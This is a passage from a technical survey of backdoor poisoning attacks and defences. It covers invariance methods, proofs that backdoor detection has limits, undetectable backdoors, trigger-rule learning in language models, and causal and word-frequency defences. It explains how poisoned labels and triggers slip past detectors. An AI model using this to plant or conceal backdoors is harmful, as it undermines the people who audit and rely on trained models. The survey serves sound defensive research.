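*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter penalty, which is the amount the loss falls when the classifier is refitted separately in each domain. In Case C this penalty is 0.014 for the trigger model and 0.007 for the object model, so the object model has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds about 7.

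But the network can again give triggered images the features of class 0. This fully backdoored model has a total loss of 0.0627 and a penalty of 0.0072, compared with 0.0619 and 0.0070 for the object model, which ignores the trigger. The values are close because each model gets 100 training labels wrong, all in domain 1 for the object model and all in domain 2 for the backdoored one. Nothing in the training data shows which domain has the false labels.

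### IRM under strong spurious correlation

In experiments without an attacker, IRM can fail in much the same way as in Case B. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a harder version of the coloured digits in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*. The digit's shape still predicts the label 75% of the time, but class 1 makes up 90% of one training domain and 10% of the other. There are now three colours, and a number ρ sets how often the colour rules hold. Most of class 1 is green in the first domain and blue in the second, while most of class 0 is red in both. In the test domain, the classes are equally common and most of class 1 is red.

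Colour now gives away the domain as well as the class, and guessing the label from the domain is right 90% of the time in training. If the features encode only the domain, they share no values across domains, so IRM has nothing to compare. The original coloured digits did not expose this weakness because their two training domains were too similar. Guo and colleagues report these accuracies in the test domain:

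| Training method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Class-conditional alignment | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with class-conditional alignment | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary training on digits without colour | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

IRM's accuracy fell sharply once ρ exceeded 0.75, the point at which colour became more reliable than shape. Balancing the classes within each domain did not help, but adding class-conditional alignment did, because features that encode the domain differ between domains even within a class. At ρ = 0.9, however, IRM with alignment was no better than IRM alone. A trigger that always appears with its target label is even more reliable than colour was at that level, although it appears in far fewer images.

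Combining IRMv1 with class-conditional matching would not solve Case B either. Guo and colleagues prove that features equal to the label satisfy both conditions, and they regard such features as the desired outcome. But when an attacker has chosen some of the labels, these features are a backdoor because they reproduce the attacker's labels too.

### Inferring domains from mixed data

Often a defender has one large dataset with no domain labels at all. Several methods try to recover useful domains from such data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL, which works as follows:

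1. Train a reference model, usually with ordinary training.
2. Keep that model fixed and give each example a probability of belonging to each of two domains. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the inferred domains with IRM or a similar method.

On the original coloured digits, ordinary training gives a reference model that relies on colour. Splitting the digits by whether their colour matches their label then gives the largest contrast between domains. Colour always predicts the label correctly in one domain and incorrectly in the other, which strongly pushes IRM to discard it. EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy in the test domain without domain labels, while IRM with the original domains reached 65.5% and ordinary training 13.8%. Creager and colleagues call their results optimistic because they reused settings that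 earlier researchers had chosen with some validation data.

EIIL depends on a reference model that has learned the spurious feature, which here is colour. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise from 25% to below 10%, shape became more reliable than colour, so ordinary training learned shape. EIIL then divided the data by shape and failed, although ordinary training did well on the same task.

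*Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) avoids this requirement by clustering the features of an ordinarily trained network. On the coloured digits, the clusters were 99.99% pure by colour but only 85.13% pure by label. Le and colleagues call the examples with the less common label in each cluster conflict samples. The first inferred domain consists of all the conflict samples, and the second contains those samples plus an equal number of examples with the more common label. IRM trained on these two domains scored 68.0%. Ordinary training scored 16.9% using the full data and 65.7% using the second domain alone, so most of IRM's gain over ordinary training on the full data came from rebalancing, not from the invariance term.

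These methods rely on an assumption about which features are spurious. Lin and colleagues prove that input–label pairs alone cannot identify the invariant features, because a different process with different invariant features could have produced the same pooled data. They demonstrate this with a second set of coloured digits in which colour is the invariant feature and shape is the spurious one. The two datasets have the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label when the domains within each are pooled. EIIL scored 67.2% on the original task and 17.8% on the new one, while IRM, which received the true domains, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports a similar failure on graphs, where two methods did not recover the true domains and did worse than ordinary training.

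In a poisoned dataset, every example with the trigger is labelled class 0, and every other example is labelled with its true class. A model that follows this rule has zero loss on every subset of the data, so it incurs zero penalty however the data is divided. Lin and colleagues note more generally that a spurious feature cannot be distinguished from an invariant one if it incurs no penalty under any division.

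If EIIL's reference model has already learned the backdoor, step 2 has no penalty to increase. If the reference model ignores the trigger, the 100 relabelled images are its only errors, and putting them in their own domain gives the strongest contrast. This division is an extreme form of Case B and heavily penalises the object model. It might still help a defender find the poisoned images, but training for invariance across these domains would strengthen the backdoor.

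Clustering could do even more harm. If the network groups triggered images with each other or with class 0, every image in the cluster has label 0, so there are no conflict samples. If it groups them by object instead, the conflict samples are the poisoned images, and the second inferred domain would be half poisoned, although only 1% of the original data were. With the coloured digits, the exceptions to the usual pattern teach the network to ignore colour, but in a poisoned dataset those exceptions are images the attacker planted.

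Le and colleagues describe a naturally occurring feature that resembles a trigger. In a collection of skin-lesion images, almost half of the benign cases include a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. They note that creating domains for invariant learning would require generating the missing images of malignant lesions with patches.

Side information about each example can help when the spurious relation varies with it. ZIN infers domains from details such as the time or place of a photograph. One test involved recognising smiling faces in data where smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN used seven extra annotations, such as whether the person wore glasses, and reached 67.3% accuracy in the worst test condition, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training and 75.0% for IRM, which received the gender labels. In a poisoned dataset, contributors' names might separate the attacker's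 images from the rest, but the result would again be Case B.

### What a defender would have to add

Predictive invariance can exclude the trigger only in Case C, so a defender needs correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. Clean data may include it by chance if it is an everyday object such as a pair of glasses, but is much less likely to include a particular red square. A defender who knows the trigger can stamp it on clean images and keep their true labels.

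With enough correctly labelled triggered images, ordinary training may be enough. If domain 2 had 900 of these images instead of 100, the best-fitting probability of label 0 for a triggered image would fall from 50% to 10%, and the model would classify these images correctly. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) tested retraining without an invariance term on 51 triggers. Retraining reduced the average attack success rate to 2.4% with the original trigger and to 3.4% with triggers reconstructed from the model.

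Invariance also works better if the objects predict the labels equally well in every domain. The false labels in the example prevent this, but a clean-label attack may not. Suppose the attacker stamps the square only on genuine class 0 images in domain 1, and the triggered images in domain 2 are correctly labelled images from other classes. The objects then satisfy predictive invariance exactly. The trigger violates it, because every triggered image in domain 1 has label 0 and none does in domain 2, so the condition separates the objects from the trigger as Liu and colleagues intended.

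Knowing that domain 2 is clean would break the tie in Case C, but a defender who knew that could train on its 10,000 images alone. An invariance method would be more valuable if the trusted domain were too small for that. But these penalties give little weight to rare violations. If domain 2 had only 10 correctly labelled triggered images, ZIN's penalty for the trigger model would fall from 0.014 to 0.0034, about half the object model's 0.0070. The defender would then need a method that lets a few trusted counterexamples outweigh any number of poisoned images that contradict them.

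## Proofs about the limits of backdoor detection

In the three cases above, predictive invariance could exclude a trigger only if the defender had images that contained the trigger and were correctly labelled. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that every backdoor defence depends on some extra information or assumption, because without it a trigger can look just like a natural feature.

### Hats and tennis balls

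In the first example, an attacker pastes computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's training pictures of cats. The altered pictures look plausible and are still correctly labelled, but adding a hat to a picture of something else now pushes the trained model towards "cat". In the second example, nobody alters the training data. An ordinary ImageNet model responds so strongly to tennis balls that pasting a small one into a picture can change its output to "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

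A short argument proves that no detector can always recognise a backdoor from the dataset alone. Suppose an attacker pasted hats onto 50 cats in one dataset, and another dataset contains exactly the same pictures because 50 owners dressed up their cats. A detector that receives only the dataset must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Lin and colleagues used similar reasoning to prove that pooled data cannot identify the invariant features.

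This argument may not apply to a defender who knows more. For instance, a defender with a trusted sample of photographs from the same source could check how often cats wear hats.

### The assumptions behind existing defences

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, often without stating it:

| Assumption | How defences use it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples are separable in a network's features | They look for outliers among the features | The attacker designs poisoned examples whose features mix with clean ones |
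| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | They search for triggers of that form | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | They separate examples by their effect on accuracy | Poisoned images with plausible labels can also teach the model real features |
| Features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter are enough for good accuracy | They train models on separate parts of the data and combine them | Rare features matter too, so the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples |

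Some other defences assume that networks learn triggers earlier than real features. Invariance methods assume that a trigger's relation to the label changes between domains, but in Case A it stays the same.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one first.

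They define a feature as any yes/no function of the input. Its support is the set of training examples for which the answer is yes, so the support of the red square is the set of pictures that contain it. To define strength, they train networks on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature, over networks whose subset contained k such examples but not the one being tested. The output here is the margin by which a network favours the example's label. The feature's strength is

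s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the gain from one more example with the feature. Pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak one.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured the strength of the red square in the poisoned CIFAR-10 data described earlier. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. Each half contained about 250 of the 500 poisoned pictures, though the exact number varied by chance. For each picture, they took the networks that had not trained on it, grouped them by how many poisoned pictures they had trained on, and averaged each group's outputs. The margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily with the number of poisoned pictures in the training data, while the margin on clean pictures stayed the same.

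Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that an effective backdoor has a low g with no poisoned examples and a high g with all of them, so s(k) must be large somewhere in between. But the detector needs s(k) to be large at the k that its random subsets contain. In one of their tests, 5% of the pictures were poisoned, so each random half contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures. With that many, the networks had already learned the trigger, and the measured strength was close to zero. Using subsets of 30% solved the problem, but they had found the problem by using the true list of poisoned pictures, which a defender does not have.

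Because a feature's strength does not depend on domains, measuring it could expose a trigger that satisfies all three invariance conditions, but could also flag a strong natural feature.

### From feature strength to a detector

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detector has to search for it:

1. Train many networks on random subsets. For each picture z, give every training example a weight, so that adding up the weights of the examples in a subset predicts the output on z.
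2. Estimate the strength of any candidate set of examples from these weights. For each z in the set, take the average weight of the set's members minus the average weight of all other examples, then average over z. The subtraction is needed because subsets have a fixed size, so one more member displaces a non-member.
3. Guess the number of poisoned examples, p. Start from a random set of p examples and keep making the swap that most increases the estimated strength, until no swap helps.
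4. Repeat step 3 from 1,000 starting points for each of several values of p. Score every example by how often it ends up in the final sets, giving more weight to smaller sets.
5. Remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the strongest set of size p is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the guess for p is right and the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples by more than 2pC√ε·n^(1/4). Here n is the size of the dataset, ε is the error of the predictions in step 1, and C is a constant.

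The second condition is very demanding, because any set of p examples counts as a feature. If only poisoned pictures affect one another, a set of 499 poisoned pictures and one clean one would be only about 0.4% weaker than the full set of 500 poisoned pictures. The predictions would have to be accurate enough to show that difference. The guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum. Finding it is NP-hard, and a commercial solver took days on a simplified version, so the experiments used the swaps in step 3 instead.

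The detector nevertheless worked well in eight tests on CIFAR-10, five of which appear below. Accuracy on triggered pictures is the share of them that the model assigns to their true class, so a successful backdoor lowers it.

| Labels of poisoned pictures | Share poisoned | AUC of the scores | Accuracy on triggered pictures, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
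| Changed | 1.5% | 0.94 | 19.9%, 85.1% | 86.6%, 85.1% |
| Changed | 5% | 0.92 | 12.9%, 83.1% | 86.7%, 83.4% |
| Changed, second attack | 1.5% | 0.74 | 49.6%, 84.1% | 86.4%, 84.8% |
| Plausible | 5% | 0.93 | 41.9%, 84.8% | 87.1%, 84.9% |
| Plausible, simpler attack | 10% | 0.96 | 52.1%, 84.7% | 86.9%, 84.8% |

The defence succeeded even with an AUC of 0.74, probably because it removed 5,000 pictures when only 750 were poisoned. An earlier defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, assumes that poisoned examples do not help with clean ones. It was more accurate than the new detector on both clean and triggered pictures in six of the eight tests. In the last test in the table, however, it reached only 71.3% on triggered pictures, so the strongest-feature assumption worked better than the older one in that test.

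The procedure does not determine whether a dataset is poisoned. It would also remove 10% of a clean dataset, possibly including pictures of the rare dog breeds.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit on deciding whether training data were poisoned. In their set-up, a fair coin determines the source of N training examples, each consisting of an input and its label. Either all of them come from a clean distribution P₀, or each has a probability γ of coming from a backdoor distribution P_b instead. The detector guesses the result of the coin toss, and its risk is the probability that it guesses wrong. They compare detectors with increasing amounts of information:

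- the trained model and M extra clean examples
- the training data and M extra clean examples
- the training data and the exact clean distribution P₀
- the training data, P₀ and P_b.

With both distributions known, the best detector checks which source makes the data more likely. The main theorem is about a detector that knows P₀ but not P_b. It must keep its risk at or below α for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it is 1 if they never produce the same example. If |X| is the number of possible examples, the detector needs

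N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so |X| is about 10^7398. For a risk of 10% and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that N must be at least 10^3697, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee a risk below 50%, the same as guessing. Detectors with less information cannot do better, however many clean examples they have. A similar limit applies to flagging triggered inputs one at a time.

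The proof resembles the birthday problem:

1. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all |X| possibilities.
2. The attacker secretly picks a random list containing a fraction β of those possibilities, and draws all poisoned examples from it.
3. Unless the attacker draws the same entry twice, the poisoned data look exactly like clean data to someone who doesn't know the list.
4. Repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of the length of the list, just as 23 people are enough for a shared birthday to be more likely than not.

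With β = 0.001, the two distributions are 99.9% apart, yet every poisoned example is one that clean data could contain.

Pichler and colleagues also describe an attack tailored to one detector, which converts each example into a single number and tests whether those numbers have the expected distribution. The attacker altered about half of 150 examples and reversed their labels without changing the numbers' distribution. The attack moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test did not detect it (p = 0.24).

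### What the bound leaves open

The theorem rules out a detector that works for every clean distribution and every sufficiently different backdoor distribution. The proof uses a clean distribution that is uniform over all possible examples. For images, these would be almost entirely visual noise, so a detector designed only for photographs could still work.

The definition also doesn't require the backdoor to work. The attacker's list in the proof is a random selection of clean examples that share no trigger, so a network trained on them would have no pattern to recognise in new inputs. An attacker who needs a high attack success rate has fewer options, and the theorem doesn't prove that all of them are undetectable.

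If clean data can never contain a poisoned example, β is zero and the bound disappears. A detector that knows P₀ can look for any example that P₀ could not have produced. If each example has a 1% chance of being poisoned, the detector would miss the attack in a dataset of 500 only when none of the examples is poisoned, which happens 0.7% of the time. Real defenders don't know P₀ exactly, so they would have to learn from clean examples which pictures are impossible.

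Pichler and colleagues prove a positive result too. A detector with risk below α exists if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

The positive result requires far more examples than the lower bound. In the Iris dataset of flower measurements, |X| is about 2.2 million. For a risk of 10% and β = 0.001, the lower bound is about 59 examples, while the positive result requires about 44 trillion, even if every example in a poisoned dataset comes from the attacker. Neither result shows what is possible between those numbers.

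Another of their theorems connects backdoor detection to recognising out-of-distribution data, meaning data drawn from a different distribution than the clean examples. Suppose that, for some restricted family of clean and backdoor distributions, clean examples alone are enough to learn a nearly optimal rule for recognising such data. A detector with enough clean examples can then do almost as well as one that knows both P₀ and P_b. The converse also holds. Trusted clean data can therefore be enough for detection, but only if the possible attacks are restricted.

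### Guarantees for restricted attacks

Some detectors have guarantees for a limited class of attacks. *CBD* (2023) gives a condition on the trigger and the model under which it is certain to detect the backdoor. It also uses calibration data to limit the rate of false alarms. Without such a limit, a guarantee of detection is useless, since a detector that always raises an alarm would catch every attack. *RPP* (2026) is guaranteed to detect poisoned examples whose trigger size is within a calculated range, provided that a stated inequality holds.

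*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) limits its claim to attacks that work, a restriction Pichler and colleagues did not impose. It reports finding no earlier defence that had both a guaranteed detection rate and a running time known to be polynomial.

Other recent methods have similar restrictions but no proof. *DeBackdoor* (2025) tests candidate triggers on a few clean inputs, but it searches only for specified types of trigger and may miss others. *SCR* (2026) looks for poisoned training examples without knowing the trigger, the target label or the share of poisoned data, but it assumes a single target label and a defender with a small set of correctly labelled clean examples. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority checks a company's models and controls the dataset and architecture. Even so, the paper acknowledges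 that the range of possible backdoors is open-ended and that its experiments could not cover them all.

Pichler and colleagues also object that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate for clean ones. The language-model detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, flagged every backdoor in the study, but two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate also scored 5% and 6% above the alarm threshold. The original false-positive rate had been measured only on clean models trained with one recipe. The paper recommends a normalised score instead.

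### Detecting a trigger at run time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees the suspect input as well as the model. The attacker can change the model in any way, not just through its training data, but has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f.
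2. A random input from that distribution becomes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, and must decide which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, f and f* could swap roles and the defender would have no basis for a decision. The hat example has the same symmetry.

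The defender learns a replacement for the model from a small random sample of inputs labelled by the model, and uses it to predict the label of the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the model's label. Because the samples are small, most of them miss the few inputs whose labels the backdoor changed.

The proof implies a success rate of at least about 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes. If d is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in 100,000, the defender succeeds at least 98.5% of the time. If it changes one in 1,000, the formula guarantees nothing. Christiano and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve this bound on the failure rate by more than a constant factor. Large networks have very high VC dimensions, so ε would have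 to be tiny for the guarantee to be useful.

This strategy can take exponential time. A fast strategy exists for any class of classifiers that can be learned efficiently, but for general circuits of polynomial size, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast strategy does noticeably better than guessing. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because an unusually deep endpoint suggests that someone added a special case.

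These results assume a random trigger, which limits how far they apply to ordinary attacks, where the attacker chooses the trigger, such as a red square. An attacker who controls training can also do more than one who only poisons data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to someone who has all the weights.

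A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods remove backdoors when the true labels are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. These methods require no assumptions about the suspect model, but nobody has shown that labels for photographs meet this condition on the data.

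### What poisoned labels can teach a model

Poisoning is a weaker form of attack, because the model must learn the trigger from examples. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, in its framework, such an attack is possible only if the class of models has spare capacity to memorise a rule irrelevant to clean data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the result and adds that a memorisation capacity of at least k allows k attacks at once. Large networks can memorise many mislabelled examples, so they probably have this capacity. The 2021 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, filtering out poisoned examples is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the backdoor. In general, the two tasks are less closely linked.

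*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide a trigger rule from a defender when the rule affects training only through the labels. If ordinary training can teach a model such a rule from a set of examples, a defender with equally many examples, each marked as triggered or not, can learn the rule by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. Under a harder rule, all 16 numbers were multiplied by secret weights and added up modulo 1,024, and the trigger was present if the result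 was at least 512. Both sides' models then stayed at about 50% accuracy, so the attack failed as well as the defence.

This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender must first obtain representative examples and know which ones contain the trigger. Kaneko tried to generate these examples with an existing method that searches a backdoored model for its trigger, in a test where the rule required up to ten secret strings to appear together. When the rule required one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When it required ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

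## Experiments on training clean models from poisoned data

A defender does not have to find the poisoned examples if training can produce a model that ignores the trigger. The most direct test of invariance as a defence would be to train networks on poisoned data with IRM or gradient reversal and measure the attack success rate. In 2025, Liu and colleagues still listed adapting invariant feature learning to backdoors as a direction for future work. Two defences from 2023, one for images and one for text, start from the same comparison between triggers and spurious features. Both work on a single pooled dataset and use no domains.

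### The attack as a common cause

The image defence is Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), from *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It is called "the causal defence" here because the unrelated certified detector described earlier is also named CBD.

Zhang and colleagues draw a causal graph with three variables: the image X, its label Y, and B, which records whether the attacker altered the example. The graph has three arrows:

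- X → Y, because what an image shows determines its label
- B → X, because the attacker adds the trigger
- B → Y, because the attacker changes the label.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them correlated even if neither affects the other. Here B opens a second path between image and label, X ← B → Y, which a model learns along with the real one in ordinary training.

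If the defender knew B for every example, causal inference would offer a standard correction:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_b P(Y | X, B = b) P(B = b)

The notation do(X) means that the image is set by intervention rather than observed in the data. The formula is called the "backdoor adjustment", but the name predates backdoor attacks and is unrelated to them. Zhang and colleagues cannot apply it because the defender does not know which examples the attacker altered. Even knowing B might not be enough. For an image with a red square, the formula requires the labels of unaltered images with a red square, and there are usually none. IRM failed in Case B for the same reason. In any case, a defender who knew B could delete the altered images.

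The graph also fits clean-label attacks poorly, because the attacker in these attacks chooses images by their label, so the arrow runs from Y to B. The graph is therefore better read as motivation for the method than as a derivation of it. The method also requires that the trigger and the real content be separable in a network's features.

### Two networks

The causal defence trains two networks on the same poisoned data:

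1. Train the first network, f_B, in the ordinary way, but stop after about five passes through the data and freeze it. Call its features R.
2. Train the second network, f_C, for 100 passes. Its features Z should predict the label while being statistically independent of R.
3. Discard f_B and use f_C.

Early stopping is meant to leave the network f_B having learned the trigger but little else. Zhang and colleagues report that after five epochs its loss on poisoned images was close to zero, while it had not yet converged on the clean ones.

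In terms of mutual information, the ideal objective for the second network is to minimise

β I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y) + I(Z; R)

The first term discourages Z from carrying unnecessary detail about the image, the second rewards information about the label, and the third penalises any overlap with the first network's features. None of these quantities is easy to compute for a large network, so the training loss uses a substitute for each:

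reweighted classification loss + dependence on R + β‖Z‖²

The substitute for I(Z; X) is the simplest. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound for features that include random noise, then set the noise to zero, which leaves a penalty on the size of Z. With zero noise the bound is infinite, so this term works as ordinary regularisation and does not really limit information.

For the label term, they use the usual classification loss but give each example a weight. If an example's loss is b under the first network and c under the second, its weight is

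w = b / (b + c)

Suppose the second network still gives ten classes equal probability, so its loss c is about 2.3. A poisoned image that the first network already fits, with a loss b of 0.01, gets a weight of 0.004. A clean image with b = 1 gets 0.30, about 70 times as much. If 10% of the images were poisoned and all images had these losses, the poisoned ones would have only 0.16% of the total weight. The protection also lasts, because the weighted loss, bc / (b + c), can never exceed b. This poisoned image can therefore add at most 0.01 to the loss, however large c becomes. The same rule reduces the weight of any clean image that the first network learned quickly.

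The dependence term uses a discriminator, as gradient reversal does, but this one receives pairs of feature vectors, one from each network, and learns to distinguish same-image pairs from pairs shuffled across images. The second network trains to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. If it fully succeeds, R provides no information about Z.

This should remove the trigger, for a reason that is easiest to see when the attacker has relabelled images of many classes. If R places all the triggered images in one cluster, independence requires their Z to look like that of a random selection of images. Features of the real content meet this requirement fairly well, since the triggered images show horses, dogs and ships in roughly the usual proportions, but features that treat them all as class 0 violate it. In a clean-label attack, however, the triggered images all truly belong to one class,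 so independence discourages features of the content as well as of the trigger.

Complete independence would be harmful anyway, because after five passes the first network has learned something about real objects, and the second network could not classify them without that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on the classification loss to preserve the useful knowledge.

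### Results in the original study

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, on a set of German traffic signs called GTSRB, and on 12 classes from ImageNet. They used six attacks:

- BadNets, a small checkerboard patch
- Trojan, another visible patch
- Blend, a faint overlay
- SIG, a wave pattern added to correctly labelled images
- Dynamic, a trigger that differs from image to image
- WaNet, a slight warp of the whole image.

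They poisoned 10% of the training data by default. On the ImageNet subset, they left out Dynamic and WaNet because they could not reproduce those attacks there.

The table gives the average attack success rate, then the average clean accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates examples that the network learns unusually fast, then trains the network to unlearn them. Decoupled training first learns features without labels, so the attacker's false labels cannot affect those features.

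| Dataset | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Decoupled training | Causal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7%, 85.1% | 10.3%, 84.6% | 4.5%, 86.4% | 1.6%, 87.0% |
| GTSRB | 99.7%, 96.3% | 8.0%, 95.0% | 3.4%, 94.9% | 1.8%, 95.2% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 99.6%, 85.7% | 5.9%, 86.9% | 2.4%, 87.3% | 0.9%, 87.9% |

The causal defence had the lowest average attack success rate on all three datasets. When there was no attack, it lowered clean accuracy only slightly, by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on GTSRB and 0.4 on the ImageNet subset, and training took 11–17% longer.

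WaNet was the hardest attack to defend against on CIFAR-10, with a success rate of 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first network learns a warp less easily than a patch, which leaves the second network less to avoid. They explain SIG's 5.4% success rate on traffic signs similarly. But on CIFAR-10, SIG had the lowest success rate of the six attacks, at 0.25%, so the type of trigger does not fully explain the difference.

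The defence kept attack success rates low across a wide range of poisoning rates on CIFAR-10. Four attacks had success rates of 0.6% to 1.1% with 1% of the data poisoned, and 1.5% to 8.8% with 50% poisoned. Clean accuracy against BadNets fell from 88.8% to 78.9% over that range, but an undefended network also lost accuracy, since half its labels were unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues chose the number of early passes and the value of β by accuracy on held-out parts of the training set, which are also poisoned. This was risky because a model that has learned the trigger scores better on this measure, as with the choice of λ in the benchmark tests. The defence still worked, perhaps because all nine combinations they searched gave fairly clean models.

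The March 2023 preprint of the study does not report what happens when each part is removed, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The reweighting alone could account for much of the method's effect, because it nearly eliminates poisoned examples from the loss. If so, independence between the two representations, the part that most resembles invariance training, might add little. Plots of the features show the intended pattern, with poisoned images forming their own cluster in R but lying near other images of their true class in Z. However, a network trained on very few poisoned images would probably produce a similar plot of Z.

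### Early learning in place of stability

The causal defence assumes that networks learn triggers sooner than content, instead of relying on stability across domains. A red square trigger has the same pixels every time and always comes with the same label, whereas horses vary in colour, pose and background, so a network would plausibly learn the square first.

Speed of learning, like feature strength, does not depend on domains, so it could reveal a trigger even in Case A, where the attacker poisons every domain alike. The causal defence requires a first network that has learned the backdoor, whereas EIIL fails if its reference model has already learned it.

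Several other defences depend on early or easy learning. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) keeps sorting examples into a clean pool and a polluted pool during training, partly by their loss. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, describe backdoors as easy to learn but hard to forget, and try to confine them to a part of the network that is cheap to replace:

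1. Divide the network into a large stem, which computes features, and a small classification head.
2. Train both on the poisoned data, while also requiring the stem's features to contain enough detail to reconstruct the image. This is meant to keep the stem from specialising in the trigger, so that the backdoor ends up mostly in the head.
3. Discard the head and train a new one on a small set of trusted images, leaving the stem fixed.

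The last step needs clean data, which the causal defence does not need. *Trap and Replace* also warns that loss can be a noisy way to pick out poisoned examples, a weakness that *Anti-Backdoor Learning* had acknowledged.

Besides noise, another difficulty is that learning speed does not distinguish spurious cues from genuine ones. A network may quickly learn both that green backgrounds go with "cow", which is spurious, and that black and yellow stripes go with "wasp", which is genuine. Rare or complicated triggers may also take longer to learn than easy objects. The assumption therefore needs testing on each new kind of trigger. Abbasi and colleagues present the causal defence as promising against semantic triggers, which are ordinary attributes such as accessories or background objects, but none of the six attacks above uses one.

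### Words that predict a label too well

In text, a defender can look for spurious features without training a network at all, because words are easy to count. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, give each word a score for how far its labels depart from those of the dataset as a whole:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p is that label's share of the whole dataset. Suppose half of all film reviews are negative. If an attacker inserts the meaningless word "mb" into 10,000 reviews and labels them all negative, the word's score is 0.5 / 0.005 = 100. An ordinary word such as "dull", which appears in 225 reviews, 90% of them negative, scores 12. The filter lists words whose scores are outliers, usually at least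 18 standard deviations from the average score, and deletes the training examples that contain these words and have the suspicious label.

Some attackers rephrase each sentence to fit a fixed grammatical template instead of inserting anything. He and colleagues address these attacks by computing the same score for grammatical structures. They parse each sentence into a tree and record the path from the top of the tree to each word, for example from the sentence to a noun phrase to an adjective phrase to an adverb. A third version of the filter removes examples by structure first and then by words.

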